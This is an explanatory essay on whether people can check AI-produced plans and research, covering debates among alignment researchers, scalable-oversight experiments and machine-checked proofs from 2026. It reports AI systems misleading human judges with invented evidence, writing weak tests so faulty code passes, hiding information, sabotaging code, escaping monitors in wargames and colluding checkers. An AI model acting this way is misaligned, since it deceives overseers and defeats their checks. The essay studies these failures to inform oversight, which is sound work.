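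Christiano's better reply was that a hidden flaw may be hard to find but easy to confirm. Other AIs would look for flaws, and people would only have to judge the ones those AIs reported. If Alice says that some software has a security hole and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking in. Christiano had looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. He asked for examples where they couldn't. Wentworth thought that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. He cited the unreliability of juries as a sign that jurors can miss the flaw in a lawyer's argument even after the opposing lawyer exposes it.

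Even if Christiano is right about flaws that someone reports, people also need to know when no flaws are left. One commenter noted that an AI could keep finding problems and people could keep fixing them without ever having reason to trust the result. Another observed that it is hard to verify that a plan contains no hidden dangerous message, even when the plan is harmless. People can reject a plan as soon as they see one fatal consequence, but to accept it they have to believe that there are none. Computer scientists use the term co-NP for problems of this kind, where a single example can quickly prove that the answer is no, but there may be no short proof that it is yes.

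In his list, Yudkowsky also objected to relying on AI checkers. An AI that designs molecular machines could hide something in its design that benefits the AI checking it, so that both gain if the design is approved. This would require a checker willing to betray its users and a designer able to make it a credible offer, so the risk is greater with very capable systems than with early ones.

Wentworth's later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), describes a failure that can happen without anyone trying to deceive. He guessed that if he thoroughly researched any of the things he had bought, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, he would usually find faults that made his life worse and were worth paying to fix. He hadn't known to look for these faults, so they hadn't affected what he bought, and the makers had no reason to remove them. Similarly, he expected people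 who delegate alignment research to AI to get work that does well on every property they know how to check and badly on others that matter.

Asking for a proof doesn't solve this. Wentworth imagined an AI giving him a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator was best for his long-term values. He couldn't verify it, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are right. A commenter replied that a buyer with limited time only needs a product that improves life, not the best possible one, and that people gain enormously from relying on work they couldn't do themselves. This reply is reasonable for refrigerators but weaker for a plan for the whole world, where people's survival might depend on a property that nobody thought to check.

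### Can people judge alignment research?

The general argument can't settle whether checking is easy for the particular work people want from AI. In *Alignment MVP* (2022), Leike proposed building a system that only needs to make faster progress on alignment than people can, instead of solving the whole problem at once. This is close to Ngo's first idea of September 2021. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) adopted the same aim, arguing that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with help from AI. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* accepts that this might be true but notes that evaluating such research is currently difficult.

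Leike argued that if the claim were false, even a human researcher who found a solution to alignment might be unable to convince anybody else that it worked. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about these questions, thought people would instead be too easy to convince, because they accept informal arguments that look good but contain hidden flaws. He cited the history of philosophy and cryptography as evidence. He added that putting the argument into mathematics wouldn't help much, since people would still need an informal argument that the mathematics described what they cared about.

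Christiano was sure that recognising a good encryption system is easier than inventing one. Dai asked him to consider AES, a widely used encryption standard. Cryptographers first had to spend years discovering the kinds of attack that a good system must resist, and Dai guessed that designing AES itself took perhaps a tenth as much effort. Even now, he said, nobody knows how to prove it secure. His example shows that checking can look easy because earlier researchers have already done much of the work, and in alignment people haven't yet done most of it.

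Leike conceded that unaided people would probably accept some bad alignment proposals, though he wasn't certain they would do so with the first useful systems. He defended a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. He wasn't sure this always holds in philosophy. He also admitted that deliberately deceptive work may be much harder to evaluate. A malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. If people suspect that some code is dangerous, they can't run it to test it, and rewriting it might be easier than finding the flaw.

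The philosopher Joe Carlsmith recast this disagreement as a distinction between kinds of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), he was most optimistic about work that people can evaluate through experiments, formal methods such as proofs, or both. He called the rest "conceptual" research, which people can judge only by argument. Relativity wouldn't count as conceptual in this sense, even though it took Einstein a great deal of abstract thought, because astronomers could test it. In his replies to comments, Carlsmith said people have a decent record of judging work in fields like biology, physics and computer science, and a worse one in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future.

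His plan is to automate the checkable research first, do a huge amount of it, and use the results to help automate conceptual research safely. He thought this had a real chance of working but could plausibly fail. Some important questions, though, are partly checkable and partly conceptual. Researchers can test whether a method keeps today's AI honest, but they need an argument to conclude that it will also work on a much more capable one. Yudkowsky's list included several reasons to expect methods to fail when AI becomes that capable, because new problems may appear only at higher levels of intelligence.

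### How often can the checker be wrong?

People may need a checker that almost never approves a bad plan, though it doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI submits 10,000 plans, of which 1% are good, and a checker approves 90 of the 100 good ones. If it also approves 5% of the 9,900 bad plans, it lets through 495 of them, and only about 15% of the approved plans are good. If it instead approves 0.01% of the bad plans, it lets through about one, and about 99% of the approved plans are good.

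How often the checker accepts bad plans matters far more here than how many good plans it rejects. If the stricter checker accepted only 45% of the sound plans, about 98% of the accepted plans would still be sound. This is the strongest argument for sending back anything unclear. Leike similarly said that people can tolerate rejecting good proposals, because they can use more computing power to get others.

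The calculation assumes that the unsound plans contain ordinary mistakes. That assumption fails if the AI selects plans for their chance of approval. Drawing more plans from the same pool until one passes does no harm, since an accepted plan is still about 99% likely to be sound. But an AI that can predict the checker's verdicts could try 10,000 variants of each unsound plan and submit the one most likely to pass. If each variant has an independent 0.01% chance of fooling the checker, about 63% of the unsound plans will have a variant that passes. Fewer than 2% of the accepted plans would then be sound, even if the checker accepts every sound plan.

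This can happen even if the AI has no wish to deceive anyone. Training that rewards approval is a search of this kind, because it strengthens whatever led people to approve. Yudkowsky warned in his list that human judges make regular, predictable errors, which an AI can learn along with everything else that earns a high score. Wentworth considered this the central problem with Leike's proposal. He argued that of all the possible ten-page documents a reviewer would consider good alignment proposals, only a tiny fraction could be correct, so selecting proposals that look good mostly finds bad ones. Another commenter illustrated this with made-up numbers. If 2^200 possible proposals look promising and 2^100 are correct, then a random promising one is almost certainly wrong.

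Christiano replied that the same counting applies to human researchers. It would mean that almost everything they wrote to look like good alignment work was convincing but bad, which he thought was only partly true. Wentworth answered that people can examine the thinking that produced their own proposals, whereas an AI could more easily fake a line of reasoning for them to follow. The count also leaves out how hard each kind of proposal is to find, which Christiano thought depended on how long the evaluation lasts. He agreed that fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but he expected good work to become the easier way to win approval in a long evaluation with well-informed critics looking for flaws.

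## 2024 to 2026: what tests of oversight and AI-made research show

While Yudkowsky, Christiano and Wentworth argued about whether people could check an AI's work, other researchers were developing scalable oversight, a group of methods meant to let people, often helped by AI, judge systems more capable than themselves. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one such method, debate, in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, and the one that convinces the judge wins. Debate relies on Christiano's point that a hidden flaw is easier to confirm than to find.

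Yudkowsky expected little from such methods. In a comment on Ngo's written case, he was unimpressed by human feedback. He also thought that iterated amplification, in which a person assisted by copies of an AI supervises the next version, was unlikely to exist before the world ended.

### Judges who know less than the debaters

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read a story, but the judges saw only the arguments and quotations that a program had matched against the text. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. These are large gains, but the debaters' advantage was access to the story, and every question had a known answer.

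In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker AIs as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate worked better than having a single AI argue for an answer that might be wrong. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped reliably only when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, and results on the other tasks were mixed. A plan to save the world would be hard to judge mainly because of its reasoning, so the mixed results are more relevant.

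In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied the effects of training an AI to win people's approval. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge the AI's answers to reading questions and its solutions to programming problems. After the training, people approved more of the AI's work, but it was correct no more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming problems. The AI had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

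Nobody had told the AI in Wen's experiment to deceive anyone, so the result is direct evidence for Wentworth's worry that selecting for approval finds work that only looks good. The experiment didn't test the long evaluations, with informed critics, in which Christiano expected good work to win.

### What happens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how oversight changes as the overseen system gets further ahead of its overseer. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer, the "Guard", tries to catch or resist an opponent, the "Houdini". They converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. A Guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)), so a Guard rated 400 points lower than the Houdini wins about 9% of the time.

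Engels and colleagues also took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. They fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with general ability, and used these to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system whose general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's.

| Game | The overseer's task | What greater general ability did | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
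|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one secret killer | Helped both sides, the villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge chooses between two debaters | Helped the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for hidden sabotage in a program | Helped the saboteur more than the auditor | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping | Helped the monitor but not the escaping AI | 9.4% |

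Debate has the highest figure, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, so at this gap the debate barely helps the judge. In the other three games, a player acting at random almost never wins.

The estimates already allow for nested oversight, which might have helped the weaker overseer. In this strategy, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for the next. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of four steps succeeds 90% of the time, all four succeed only 66% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that extra steps help when the game favours the overseer, but a single step is best when the game favours the opponent.

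Some details are more encouraging than the totals. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were better at writing working sabotage but no better at hiding it from the auditor. The sabotage was also simple, so people could often spot it. But researchers had instructed the models to deceive, and a model that had learned deception in training might be better at it. Two advanced debaters might also cooperate to fool the judge, which is close to Yudkowsky's objection to AI checkers.

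In three of the games, the rules or a known answer can determine the outcome. Wargames is the only one about plans for acting in the world, and in it another AI narrated the events and decided whether the escape had worked. It therefore measures how well models escape in a story. The success rates are also far below those that dangerous technologies usually have to meet. Engels and colleagues cite an American standard that nuclear reactors should have less than one core accident per 10,000 years of operation.

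### Flaws nobody can locate, and steps approved in advance

Debate has another weakness that experiments with short questions don't reveal. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many plausible steps that no one can find where the argument goes wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge an error.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how probable each claim is, without having to locate the error. The researchers proved that under certain assumptions this stops the dishonest side from winning just by making its argument impossible to search for errors.

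The theorem assumes, among other things, that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't overturn the conclusion. A chain of 1,000 independent steps that must all hold is not stable, because if each step is 99.9% likely instead of certain, the conclusion is only about 37% likely. A plan that works only if many things all go right would have the same problem. The theorem is about an idealised debate, and nobody yet knows how often real arguments about alignment would be stable enough.

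*MONA* (2025), by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, is the closest trained counterpart to Ngo's idea of a system whose aims concern its plans and not their outcomes. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an AI for a good final result and strengthens all the steps that led there, including any that an overseer would have rejected. In MONA, an overseer judges in advance how useful each step looks, and the AI never receives credit for what happens later. The foresight comes from the overseer, so training gives the AI no reason to set up a trick that would succeed only several steps later.

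In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, it learned to write tests so easy that a faulty program would pass them. Farquhar and colleagues got similar results in two other experiments. With ordinary training, a model reviewing loan applications passed itself hidden information about applicants, and a simple simulated robot learned to block a camera.

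All of these tasks were small, and the researchers knew what good behaviour looked like. MONA also doesn't prevent an AI from fooling the overseer within a single step. Rewarding an AI for writing a whole plan at once that looks good to people would repeat the kind of training that Wen and colleagues studied. The plan may be safer if people approve each small step because they understand it, but the AI will then have trouble learning any strategy whose value people can't see. Yudkowsky thought a pivotal act would need such a strategy.

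Rewarding an AI for individual steps doesn't always make it less capable. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Lightman and colleagues in which feedback on each step of a mathematical solution worked significantly better than feedback on the final answer alone, though people know how to judge the steps in mathematics.

### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, people can also do without a fallible judge. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof written in the computer language Lean. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line, and it tightly constrains how the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge published a four-page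 note and the code, but no paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

The Lean code for the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines long. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the work took months of repeated guidance from an expert, and that versions in ordinary mathematical writing ran to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody could have refereed the proof by reading it, but Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independently written checker checked the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes.

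A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof. The communities ran the checkers on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original couldn't interfere. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. Sutherland used Claude to run his checks, but the checkers determined the result, and other people repeated the process without having to trust Claude.

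They had reason to be this careful. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and that people began to worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who wrote one of the verified checkers, has not seen an AI try this unprompted, but the precautions would work even if one did. People can therefore accept this proof without understanding it or trusting whatever wrote it. Nobody has yet made that possible for a plan.

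### What mathematicians still had to check

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was much less uniform. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. It published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 of those problems and withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

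About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code. People have to rely on expert readers to check the other roughly 400. OpenAI withdrew three papers, all without Lean code. That is a low rate, but it includes only errors that somebody found within a day.

Even when there is code, somebody has to check that it proves the right thing. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who promotes Lean, explains the problem in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. It looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement without reporting an error.

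An expert would notice this mistake at once, but many statements are far longer. Buzzard mentions a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, that takes more than 10,000 lines just to state. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, he counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not said that it did. One of these papers announces a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a lesser corollary.

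A committee of five experts met the same problem with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) spent part of their review, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. In a later statement, Douglas and colleagues reported that the theorem OpenAI had offered as a test was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on, a fault that proof checkers do not detect.

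The Riemann hypothesis was easier in this respect because experts had already vetted its statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library. A plan for preventing an AI catastrophe has no such statement, so somebody would have to define catastrophe, describe how the world works, and say what the plan's opponents might do. A machine could check the deduction from those assumptions, but people would have to judge the assumptions, as Wentworth argued about his refrigerator.

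### How the forecasts of 2021 have fared

Yudkowsky had written that he could accept an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, and this has now happened. It fits the order he expected, but it doesn't count as a successful bold prediction because he didn't say it would happen. In their discussion of science in autumn 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was "shallower" than science. Yudkowsky said he would be astonished if keeping up with the most advanced human mathematics turned out to be harder than developing molecular machines. Ngo predicted that AI would master mathematics as it had mastered Go, with some new techniques but without deep general thought.

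It is much harder to tell whether AI did it that way. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. That could come from deep understanding or from a huge number of shallow steps, and the finished proof doesn't show which.

Yudkowsky was more sceptical about science papers. He was "pretty sure" there would be no headline saying that GPT-4 had started to produce reasonable science papers that were actually correct. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and no such headline appeared. His answer was still largely no for a GPT-5 with the same design as GPT-3 but more layers and training. GPT-5 is a poor test of that prediction, because by 2025 OpenAI had added a great deal of reinforcement learning to the training method he had in mind.

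He then considered whether people might, by any means, get correct science papers out of shallow systems within five years. He suspected that if they did, the systems would have learned something deep along the way. Almost exactly five years later, OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts. They show that an AI can write correct research papers in bulk, but the papers are in mathematics, which he had set apart from experimental science. His forecast is also hard to refute, because he could take any success in science as a sign that the system was no longer shallow.

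Ngo had similarly pointed out at the time that Yudkowsky's view allowed that even narrow AIs could write papers that reviewers liked, because Yudkowsky didn't trust the reviewers. Yudkowsky recalled that three MIT students had fooled scientific journals with a program that generated nonsense. Machine-checked proofs at least remove this source of doubt, so nobody can attribute the Riemann result to a failure of peer review.

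### General models that also act

Yudkowsky's exception for proofs was about shallow theorem-provers, whereas Claude is a general model that converses, writes software and answers questions about almost any subject. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a staff member had simply asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The model did not prove it, but it raised the proportion of the zeta function's zeros that mathematicians could prove to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

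People also use Claude as an agent. Sutherland, for example, checked the proof with Claude Code, a version that can run commands on a computer. As Yudkowsky predicted, it takes little to turn a system that writes answers into one that acts on them, and developers do this routinely because agents are useful. The evaluator METR (in August 2026) and Anthropic (in September) reported that AI agents had broken into real outside systems during security tests.

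This weakens Ngo's hope that very capable research systems would be narrow, or would have little ability to act. It doesn't show that a model becomes dangerous by learning to prove theorems, since its developers also trained it for many other things, including work as an agent. It also doesn't confirm Yudkowsky's view that a mind able to do deep science would be too dangerous to use. General models have produced mathematics beyond what people had achieved, and people have used it safely. But whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on what its author wants, and no one has yet found a way to make that true of a plan.
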